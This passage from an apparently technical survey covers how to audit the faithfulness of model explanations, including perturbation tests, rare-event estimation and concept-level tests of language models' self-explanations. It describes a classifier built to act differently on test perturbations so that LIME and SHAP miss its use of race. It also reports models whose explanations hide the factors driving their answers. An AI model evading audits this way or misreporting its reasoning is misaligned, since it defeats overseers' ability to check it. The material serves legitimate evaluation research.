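So far, the tester could run the model on any input, but rejected job applicants can only pool the decisions and explanations they received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases such a group would need in order to check the explanations.

In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's setting, the auditor receives $n$ inputs drawn independently from the data distribution $\mu$. For each input $x$, the auditor also sees the classifier's output $f(x)$, which is one of two classes, and an explanation. The explanation consists of a region $R_x$ that contains $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to agree with $f$ inside the region. Anchors fits this format, with a box as the region and a constant as the classifier. They interpret gradient explanations as a ball with a linear classifier.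 Shapley values don't fit because they have no clear region.

The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of the data in its region on which the simple classifier is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big(g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\big).$$

For an Anchors explanation, the local loss is one minus the probability in δ-sufficiency, with the actual data as the perturbation distribution. The auditor must estimate what share of explanations have a local loss of at least some threshold $\gamma$.

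The difficulty depends on the *locality* $\lambda$, the share of the data that falls inside the smallest region of any explanation:

$$\lambda=\inf_x\ \mu(R_x),$$

where $x$ ranges over all the inputs that can occur. To find out whether an explanation holds in its region, the auditor needs other cases from that region. If the region covers one applicant in a million, a record of 10,000 applicants will contain on average 0.01 of them.

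The auditor might still hope to combine weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this can fail. For every auditor there are a classifier and an explainer with locality $\lambda$ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least one third, as long as

$$n\ \le\ \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, and $\varepsilon$ is the larger of two tolerances, the relative error $\varepsilon_1$ allowed in the threshold and the absolute error $\varepsilon_2$ allowed in the estimated share. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the number of cases needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. The proof constructs classifiers for which fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ cases from a region give no information about which classifier is in use. With the constants in the proof, 42 million cases are not enough for a tolerance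 of 0.01 and a locality of $10^{-12}$.

The theorem requires tolerances below 1/48, a threshold below 1/3, a locality below $\varepsilon_2^2$ and a mild condition on the data. It is a worst-case result, so particular explainers may be easier to audit.

They also give an auditing method that works when the regions are large enough. It splits the cases into two groups and checks the explanations from one group against the cases from the other that fall inside their regions. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

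$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases. This also grows as $1/\lambda$, so the two bounds match in their dependence on locality as the tolerances shrink.

To show how small locality can get, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with slightly different radii and a third of the data on each. The classifier outputs 1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. An explanation of its output at a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear classifier. A small enough ball avoids the middle sphere but contains only a tiny cap of the outer one. A larger ball includes parts of both, and a flat boundary can't separate the curved surfaces well. They prove that every such explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. That is less than a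 billionth in 20 dimensions and about $6\times10^{-48}$ in 100 dimensions.

For real image classifiers, their evidence is less direct. They argue that a pixel-level explanation of one photograph is so specific that its region would contain almost no other natural photographs. This seems right, but the theorem about spheres doesn't prove it. They consider Anchors auditable on tables with few columns. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) later reached a similar conclusion for explanations with a constant classifier. In their theory, the number of samples needed depends on how many cases one can pick without any of them lying in another's region. If there are many small, separate regions, each needs its own samples, because samples from one can't be used to estimate the average in another.

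These results are much less discouraging for a tester who can choose the inputs. If the tester holds the rationale's features fixed, every draw falls inside the region, so 185 runs are enough to estimate the local loss to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however small $\lambda$ is. If the claim is about real applicants, the tester may have to search about $1/\lambda$ records to find each applicant in the region, but only has to run the model on those applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model, but even that auditor can't tell model A from model B by sampling.

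### Models that treat perturbed inputs differently

Inputs generated for a test often look unlike real ones, and a model can behave differently on them. In an early demonstration, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues found that the inputs LIME generates from criminal-justice records are easy to tell apart from the real records. They then built a classifier that decided purely by race on inputs that looked real, but used a feature unrelated to race on inputs that looked generated. LIME and SHAP query the model mostly on generated inputs, so they often attributed its decisions to the unrelated feature. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

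More draws would not have exposed the classifier, because the estimates were roughly right about the inputs tested. Suppose one perturbation in a million looks real and the model uses race only on those. Then the statement "race has no effect on at least 99.9% of perturbations" is true, and 10,000 draws will almost certainly support it. But the statement is useless to a defendant, because the model does use race on real records like theirs.

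Even when nobody intends to deceive, a language model that has rarely seen text with half the words masked may respond to the gaps instead of the words that remain. A confidence interval accounts only for the error from sampling a limited number of perturbations, so it doesn't get wider when the perturbations are unrealistic.

### Searching for a counterexample

A tester who suspects that a strict claim is false can search for a counterexample instead of sampling at random. A simple search tries single-word changes, keeps the one that most reduces the model's score for its original answer, and repeats. If the answer changes while the rationale stays fixed, the strict claim is false.

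The search may find no counterexample even when the claim is false. For the toy classifier $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee x_3$ on the input $(1,1,1,1)$, setting both $x_1$ and $x_3$ to 0 flips the output, but no single change does. Because the output is only 0 or 1, it gives no basis for choosing which single change to keep, so a search for a counterexample to the rationale $\{4\}$ stops without finding one. Random sampling does better here, since three of the eight combinations of the free features are counterexamples.

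Better searches can try several changes at once or use the network's gradients, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where no search would work. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Even if some input produces a given hash, no search will find it in practice.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, add that a search can find a failure so rare that it would never occur in practice. Whether that is a problem depends on the claim. One extremely rare counterexample refutes strict sufficiency but has almost no bearing on whether a rationale is 0.99-sufficient.

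In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a directed search on models with known flaws. They trained models to predict death or dependency after a stroke, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, and had the language model GPT-6 Astra audit every copy three times. It could choose its own queries but saw only the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A script found all 24 flaws, but it was written with knowledge of the kinds of flaw to look for.

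This is good evidence that a directed search finds large flaws, but little evidence that it finds rare ones. The patient groups whose risk the flawed models underestimated made up 6% to 13% of the training patients, so even a small random sample would have included some. The language model also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their planned test. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A counterexample from a search is therefore worth rerunning before anyone relies on it.

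### Estimating the probability of rare failures

A directed search runs the model mostly where failures are likely, so the share of failures it finds exaggerates how common they are. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. The tester draws perturbations from a second distribution $Q$ that makes failures more frequent, and weights each failure by how much more often $Q$ produces it than the declared distribution $\mathcal D$ does:

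$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}(\text{failure})=\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}\left[\frac{\mathcal D(z)}{Q(z)}\,\mathbf 1(z\text{ is a failure})\right].$$

Suppose the declared test masks each of 20 words with probability one half, and the output changes only when all 20 are masked. The failure rate is $2^{-20}$, slightly less than one in a million. If the tester instead masks each word with probability 0.9, all 20 are masked in about 12% of draws. Each such failure gets a weight of $2^{-20}/0.9^{20}$, or about $7.8\times10^{-6}$. A thousand draws will contain about 122 failures, enough to estimate the true rate with a typical error of about 9%.

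The method is unbiased, but it can miss a type of failure entirely. Suppose the output also changes when a perturbation masks only the first word. This doubles the true failure rate, but $Q$ produces that perturbation only about once in $10^{19}$ draws. The tester would almost certainly report half the true rate, and nothing in the sample would show the mistake. Choosing $Q$ well depends on knowing roughly where all the failures are.

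Wu and Hilton compared ways of choosing $Q$ automatically. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random input text. The rare event was the model giving a particular target token the highest probability of coming next. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 targets for which the event had a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They estimated these probabilities from about 4.3 billion random samples, so the lowest estimates rest on only about four occurrences. Each method then estimated the probabilities with 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of the events even once.

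The best methods were two forms of importance sampling that use gradients to find input tokens that make the target more likely. One treats each position separately and did better on the smallest model. The other chooses each token based on the rest of the text and did better on the larger models. A third method takes the network's final activations from ordinary samples, splits each into two parts and recombines parts from different samples. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is reliable only if the two parts vary independently. This third method did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

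These results are encouraging for very small models, but the tokens in each input were independent of one another, and the event was a single output token. The methods also often returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton corrected for this with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a tester in practice wouldn't know those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the same problem and found that searching over inputs often fails for the rarest events, and that recombining activations tends to overestimate their probabilities.

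Parulekar and Liu instead use *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. A perturbation test could run 1,000 perturbations, keep the 100 that bring the model closest to changing its answer, and generate 1,000 new ones that are similar to those and at least as close. If it takes six such rounds to change the answer, and a tenth of the perturbations pass each round, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, from about 6,000 runs. The method needs a score for how close the model is to failing, and it can't find a failure if similar perturbations don't raise that score. Parulekar and Liu apply it to a fitted distribution of activations, so their estimates are unbiased only to the extent that this distribution matches the real one.

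In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to full-size models using only prompts and replies. They measured how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer in ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. But they generated the prompts as random sequences of tokens, with the help of a second language model's embeddings. They warn that the probabilities are for comparing models under that distribution and do not estimate how often extremely long answers occur in ordinary use.

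Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. For each of a few hundred test prompts, they measure the probability that the model produces some unwanted output, even if it never does so in the test. They then predict how high this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set. If $p_n$ is the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln(-\ln p_n)=u+v\ln n,$$

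and fit the constants $u$ and $v$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test. This means that $-\ln p_n$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Applied to an explanation, suppose one perturbation in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of changing the model's answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then $-\ln p_n$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the pattern continues, one perturbation in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance and one in a million at least a 26% chance.

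The method was tested on four Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than that.

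The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues checked them only on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. For model B, the method would forecast no failures, because an isolated exception doesn't affect the probabilities for any other perturbation.

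## Deciding which perturbations count

The probability in δ-sufficiency depends on the perturbation distribution, and changing the distribution can reverse which of two rationales passes. Consider the toy classifier $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee x_3$ with input $(1,1,0,1)$, and suppose the tester randomizes each free feature independently, setting it to 1 as often as it equals 1 in some dataset. In one dataset, feature 1 equals 1 in 90% of records, while features 2 and 3 each equal 1 in 10%. The rationale $\{2\}$ then preserves the output with probability 0.91, and the rationale $\{1\}$ with probability 0.19. In a second dataset, the frequencies of features 1 and 2 are swapped, so the two probabilities swap too. If δ is 0.9, only $\{2\}$ passes with the first dataset, and only $\{1\}$ passes with the second.

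With text, the distribution has to specify which words change and how. The *operator* is the rule for how they change. The table applies four common operators to the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", with the rationale words "gorgeous" and "seductive" held fixed. The review and the results for deletion and random replacement come from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026).

| Operator | Possible result | Side effect |
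|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "gorgeous seductive" | Shortens the text and breaks its grammar |
| Masking | "___ gorgeous ___ seductive ___" | Inserts a symbol that the model may never have seen |
| Random replacement | "gorgeous a seductive an" | Adds words with meanings of their own |
| Rewriting by another model | "a gorgeous, slow, seductive play" | Lets the other model decide what else changes |

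In Basu and Chakraborty's illustration, the classifier gives the full review a positive score of 0.78 and an empty one 0.50. The rationale scores 0.72 when the other words are deleted and 0.61 when they are replaced at random. It therefore preserves 79% of the difference between the full and the empty review under deletion, but 39% under random replacement.

### Unnatural inputs

Most operators produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Critics had often objected that this makes the scores ambiguous, because a fall in confidence could come from the missing words or from the strangeness of what remains. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, rejected this argument. They pointed out that for a single trained model, the change in the input clearly caused the change in the output.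 Training on such text might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different model.

Their own objection was that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a mask symbol. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a bare mask symbol, which never appeared in the sentiment data. That output depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting weights, so the explanation partly reflects those accidents too.

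To compare operators, Hase and colleagues removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from test inputs and recorded how far the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fell. They treated a smaller fall as a sign that the altered input was less unusual for the model. The best operators were replacing the words with mask symbols and setting the network to ignore them. Deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than the best operator did. The worst operator averaged the classifier's predictions over replacement words that a language model proposed, and it regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best.

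The result for proposed words shows a weakness of accuracy as a measure. If a language model replaces "witty" with "dull", the new review is natural but has a different meaning. A classifier that labels it correctly will still lose accuracy, because it is scored against the old label.

To remedy this, Hase and colleagues also trained the model on a perturbed copy of each text, with 50% to 95% of the words removed and the original label kept. This lowered accuracy on unperturbed texts by 0.7 points on average, raised accuracy on perturbed texts by up to 22.9 points, and almost eliminated the differences between operators.

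Retraining also changed which explanations looked best. On pairs of sentences, with ordinary models, Anchors had a sufficiency score of 11.9 percentage points and LIME had 20.0, where lower is better. With the retrained models, LIME did better, scoring 27.1 to Anchors' 31.0. Another method, which tried random rationales and kept the best one, scored −1.5 on the ordinary models and 15.4 on the retrained ones. A negative score means that the models were more confident in their prediction when given only the rationale than when given the whole text. Hase and colleagues conclude that unnatural inputs make the metric easier to exploit, because a search can find odd fragments that push confidence to an extreme.

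This remedy suits developers who are still training their model, but anyone explaining a model already in use has to choose an operator and accept its side effects.

### Comparing a rationale with random words

Removing most of a text usually damages a prediction no matter which words go, so a large drop does not show that the rationale contains the right ones. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each rationale with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The rationale's *win rate* is the share of random sets that it beats, so a rationale no better than chance has a win rate of about one half.

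Comparison with randomly chosen steps can undermine a high score. In one test on the written reasoning steps of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the steps that an explanation marked as important had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat randomly chosen steps only 19% of the time.

Their main experiment tests seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts from each of four English datasets. The rationale is the top 20% of tokens, ranked by either attention weights or gradients. One operator deletes all the other tokens. The second replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that give away the label. The table shows some of the win rates for attention.

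| Model and task | Deletion | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as evidence of faithfulness. Of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, five had win rates above 55% under one operator and below it under the other, including the first three in the table. The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is extreme, since the win rates under the two operators differed by less than three points in half of the combinations.

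They also report that explanations did worse than random in 18 of the 56 tests that used deletion. However, half of those 18 win rates were within five points of 50%, which is about the margin of error. Most of the clear failures involved gradients. For example, in a review that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, the gradient method picked out the word "a".

Masking produced a third result. On 100 short reviews, GPT-2's attention rationales won 60% of the time with deletion but only about 13% of the time with either of two mask symbols. BERT was originally trained to fill in mask symbols, but GPT-2's training included none, so Hase and colleagues' preference for masking does not apply to GPT-2.

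Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend reporting at least two operators and treating disagreement between them as real uncertainty. They also suggest reading the two results as "informative bounds", which goes too far because a third operator can give a result outside that range. For GPT-2 on short reviews, deletion gave 61% and random replacement gave 52%, but masking was far below both.

### Are these tests reliable for language models?

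Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that perturbation tests are not suitable for the explanations that language models write about their own answers. Theirs is an opinion paper without new experiments, and it raises several problems:

- A model can give different answers to the same prompt.
- A trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change the answer.
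- A model may rely on knowledge stored in its weights, so it can go on predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has gone.
- Unnatural text may make it refuse to answer.
- Text written by another model may contain patterns that it can exploit.

Repeated queries deal with the first problem. The second is serious, and Basu and Chakraborty's results are evidence of it. When they tried five wordings of the instruction that accompanied short reviews, the win rate of GPT-2's attention rationales ranged from 43% to 73%. But sensitivity to wording is a property of the model that a tester can measure by making harmless edits and comparing their effects with those of the edits under test.

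The third problem is partly an argument for the tests. If the answer depended on certain words, according to an explanation, but removing them doesn't change the answer, the test has found something wrong with the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this.

Refusals and hidden patterns are harder to handle, because the model may be responding to the perturbation operator instead of the missing information. The best response is to state which operator was used and interpret each score relative to it. The claim "With all other words deleted, these ten words preserve the answer" is true or false of the model, however odd the shortened text looks. It is misleading only if someone leaves out the condition that all other words were deleted.

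Under this reply, the score is still true but not always useful. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would have happened with a different income, and deleting the word "income" doesn't test that. The perturbation operator should make the kind of change the explanation is about. For most written explanations, that means changing a fact and leaving the rest of the text intact.

### Larger units

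Changing facts instead of tokens also makes the perturbation set smaller. If each token can be kept or deleted, a 1,000-token prompt has $2^{1000}$ versions, or about $10^{301}$. A tester could instead divide the prompt into eight *concepts*, which are units such as a patient's age that change as a whole. If each concept is either present or absent, there are $2^8=256$ versions.

A tester can run all of these. If a rationale names two of the eight concepts, checking whether it is strictly sufficient takes $2^6=64$ versions. Sampling 50 answers to each version, to allow for random decoding, takes 3,200 queries, which cost about three dollars at a tenth of a cent each. The result covers every combination of the listed concepts, but only in the wording the tester used for each.

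*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that perturbs units of language (paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words). It produces attributions for tasks such as summarising an article or answering questions about a passage. MExGen starts with large units and splits only the most important ones.

Suppose a document has 20 sentences of 25 words each. Dropping each word in turn would take 500 model runs. MExGen can instead drop each sentence in turn, which takes 20 runs, and then split only the two sentences with the largest effects into words. Scoring the resulting 18 sentences and 50 words takes another 68 runs, for a total of 88.

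Because the model's output is text, MExGen must also measure how much an answer has changed. One option is the fall in the log probability of the original answer. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can measure the similarity between the old and new answers instead. In one example, the input contains two sentences about Beyoncé, and the model's answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the second sentence, the answer is that the text doesn't include this information. When the tester removes only the words "and raised", the answer is that she was born in Houston, which is a much smaller change.

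Monteiro Paes and colleagues graded explanations by dropping the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the answer changed. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. It also did better than asking the model to rank the units itself, although with DeepSeek-V3 the difference was small on one of the two datasets (14.1 against 13.5). This test somewhat favours MExGen, which also computes its scores by dropping units from the text.

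Testing large units before small ones can miss repeated information. If two sentences both say that Beyoncé was born in Houston, dropping either one leaves the answer unchanged. The simplest version of MExGen, which drops one unit at a time, would give both sentences scores near zero and never split them into smaller units. Other versions drop several units together, but one of these combines only units that are near each other in the text.

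### Measuring the effect of a concept

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the concepts a model mentions in its written explanations are the ones that influence its answers. It uses multiple-choice questions that come with background information, and the procedure has five steps.

1. A second language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, lists the concepts in the question, their current values and plausible alternatives. It also assigns each concept to a category, such as identity or behaviour.
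2. The same model rewrites the question, changing or removing one concept and leaving everything else alone.
3. The model under test answers the original question and each rewritten one 50 times, with an explanation every time.
4. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as reasons for the answer.
5. The tester compares the concepts' effects on the answers with how often the explanations credit them.

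The *causal effect* of a concept $C$ measures how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes from its actual value $c$ to another value $c'$, averaged over the set $\mathbb C'$ of alternatives:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb C'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb C'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\big\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer and $x_{c\to c'}$ is the rewritten question. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

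In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. Over 100 trials the model chose A 26% of the time. When Matton and colleagues swapped the candidates' genders and nothing else, it chose A 70% of the time. The causal effect of gender, for this one change, is

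$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74}\approx 0.42.$$

The *explanation-implied effect* (EE) of a concept is the probability that an explanation credits it with influencing the answer, averaged over the original question and the rewritten ones. Gender had an EE of 0 because none of the explanations mentioned it; they cited age, skills and personality instead.

Faithfulness on a question is then the Pearson correlation, across its concepts, between the causal effects and the explanation-implied effects. A score of 1 means that mentions of a concept increase linearly with its influence, and a negative score means that the explanations tend to mention less influential concepts more often. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

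### One question in detail

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who both signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man wanted help measuring, and the rich man was making sure the oven was hot enough. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, or choose "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE, EE | GPT-4o: CE, EE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: CE, EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
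| What they signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always credited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answer, and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect.

The kind of change matters here too, because removing information and swapping it exposed different effects. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question. Without the information about wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who was asking for help. They had explained their original answers by saying that the situation was ambiguous, but it was just as ambiguous either way. Matton and colleagues suggest that the mention of social status triggered the models' safety training. Swapping the two men's wealth showed that GPT-3.5 was more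 than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one.

GPT-3.5 still scores 0.72, even though its explanations almost never mention wealth. Correlation is high when the order and proportions are roughly right, so a model can score well despite one important omission. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of mentions, so a model that cited every concept a tenth as often would get the same score.

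### Sharing evidence between questions

Fifty answers per version is a small sample for estimating these effects. If the model gives an answer to a rewritten question that it never gave in 50 tries on the original, the divergence computed directly from the counts is infinite. Most questions also have only a few concepts, and a correlation computed from only three points is very unstable.

Matton and colleagues therefore estimate the effects for all the questions together with a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. The model gives more weight to weak evidence that identity matters in one question if identity matters in most questions, and less weight to a single large effect if it rarely does.

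A second hierarchical model estimates faithfulness. It rescales the two kinds of effect so that, on each question, the correlation equals the slope of a line fitted to the points. It then assumes that the slopes for different questions vary around a common value, which is the dataset's faithfulness score.

For the bake-sale question, calculating the correlation directly from GPT-4o's rounded numbers gives −0.50, whereas the published score is −0.34, which is closer to the model's dataset score of 0.56. Claude's three causal effects all round to 0.03, so the rounded numbers have no variation to correlate. Claude's score of 0.45 must depend on differences too small to show in the table and on evidence from other questions. Sharing evidence across questions makes dataset scores more stable, but it also makes each question's score partly a prediction from the other questions.

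Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions from BBQ, which contains ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias, and 30 from MedQA, which contains questions from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% probability of containing the true score under the statistical model's assumptions.

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
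| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The oldest model's explanations scored as the most faithful, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. The findings about particular concepts are more useful. In one medical case, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and then refuses food and treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of long-term therapy (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

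### Omissions and false citations

A single correlation does not distinguish between two faults an explanation can have. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian et al., 2026), a follow-up to *Walk the Talk?* with two of the same authors, calls an explanation *incomplete* if it leaves out a concept that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites one that did not. GPT-4o's explanations in the bake-sale example were both incomplete and unsound.

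*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly distinguishes four cases, according to whether a factor was influential and whether the explanation mentioned it. A test that covers only influential factors can't detect when an explanation cites a factor that had no influence, so a model could get a perfect score by mentioning everything in the prompt.

Luo and colleagues propose a way to reduce omissions. They ask the model for an answer and an explanation. A second model deletes from the question every concept that the explanation didn't credit. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and that answer is the final one. If the nurse explanation doesn't mention gender, the model has to choose again without knowing the candidates' genders.

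They tried this on questions with a hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options, and selected questions where the hint had changed the model's answer. The correlation between causal effects and the effects implied by the explanations rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. This is an easy case, because each input had only two concepts, the question and the hint, and the method deletes any hint that isn't given as a reason in the explanation.

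On 100 BBQ questions the gains were smaller. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma, from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B and hardly at all for Qwen3.5-9B, and the intervals overlapped in every case. For Qwen3.5-27B, the number of hidden concepts fell from 12 to 6. Luo and colleagues counted a concept as hidden if its causal effect was well above its rate of mention, after putting both on a common scale. The ordinary model also had 25 unsound citations, which deleting uncredited concepts does not address. Adding a second method, in which the model answers sub-questions in separate conversations, reduced the unsound citations to 12.

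The method changes the answer to fit the explanation. This is useful if the hidden influence is an unwanted bias, but the original answer still has no faithful explanation. The method also relies on the model attributing its answer to the same concepts each time. Qwen3.5-9B was inconsistent, so different runs deleted different concepts, and the method created about as many new hidden influences as it removed.

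### What a list of concepts leaves out

A test that changes only listed concepts can't detect an influence that isn't on the list. The second model lists facts in the text, so it will probably leave out the order of the candidates and the format of the prompt, although either might affect the answer. An explanation can then get a perfect score even if it omits the main cause.

Changing one concept at a time can miss shared influence, just as dropping one sentence at a time can. If an application reveals a candidate's gender through her first name, her college and her sports team, changing any one of these might have no measurable effect even if gender decides the answer. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together in future work. Eight concepts form only 28 pairs, and testing all 256 combinations can reveal any shared influence among the listed concepts.

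The score also depends on how the input is divided into concepts. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scored explanations for the same 1,000 BBQ records using different groupings. The average score was 0.71 with five concepts and 0.79 when those five were merged into two. Coarser groups make it easier for an explanation to name the right one, so scores based on different groupings aren't comparable.

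In one case from the same paper, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given several paragraphs and asked how many copies of a work by Roald Dahl had sold. It answered that the text didn't include the number, and its explanation gave all the importance to a single paragraph. But removing any one of the paragraphs was enough to change the answer, so the test could detect the influence of each.

Finally, the rewriting model can make mistakes, and the procedure will attribute the effects of those mistakes to the concept. The nurse question identifies one candidate as a man and refers to him as "he". If the rewriting model changes "man" to "woman" but leaves the pronoun, the model under test may be reacting to the contradiction. Luo and colleagues found that their rewriting model often confused which answer option referred to which person in BBQ questions. They fixed this by relabelling the people "Person 1"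 and "Person 2", which made the scores more valid, but they were no longer testing the original questions.

A tester can estimate how much rewriting alone changes the answers by asking the rewriting model to rephrase the question without changing any concept. If answers move by 0.05 on average after these neutral rewrites, a causal effect of 0.05 is no evidence that a concept matters. This control would not catch errors that occur only when the rewriting model has to change a fact, so someone still has to read a sample of the rewritten questions.

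## Faithfulness as prediction of the model on unseen inputs

An explanation that is true of a model should help someone predict what the model does with other inputs. Faithfulness can therefore be defined as the extent to which an explanation improves predictions of the model's outputs on unseen inputs from a stated distribution, compared with a baseline that doesn't use the explanation. This definition doesn't require testing every possible input.

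When the output is a label, each prediction is right or wrong, and the score can be the share of the baseline's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where the two $A$s are the accuracies of predictions made with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this *normalized simulatability gain*. Suppose someone predicts 70% of a model's outputs correctly without the explanation and 78% with it. The explanation has added 8 of the 30 percentage points that were available, so the gain is 27%. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means that it misled.

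Both accuracies are averages over test cases, so they can be estimated from a random sample no matter how many inputs are possible. In the example, suppose the explanation corrected 110 wrong predictions out of 1,000 test cases and made 30 right ones wrong. The improvement is then 8 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points at 95% confidence, or roughly 19% to 34% of the possible gain. The score becomes unstable when the baseline is already very accurate. If the baseline is right 97% of the time, each extra percentage point counts as a third of the possible gain.

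### Turning an attribution into predictions

Adding up an attribution's numbers for the features that remain visible gives a prediction for any masked input. This sum is a *surrogate model*, a simple formula that stands in for the real one. The tester fits it to the outputs for some random masks and scores it on others. The score is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m\big(f(m)-\hat f(m)\big)^2}{\sum_m\big(f(m)-\bar f\big)^2},$$

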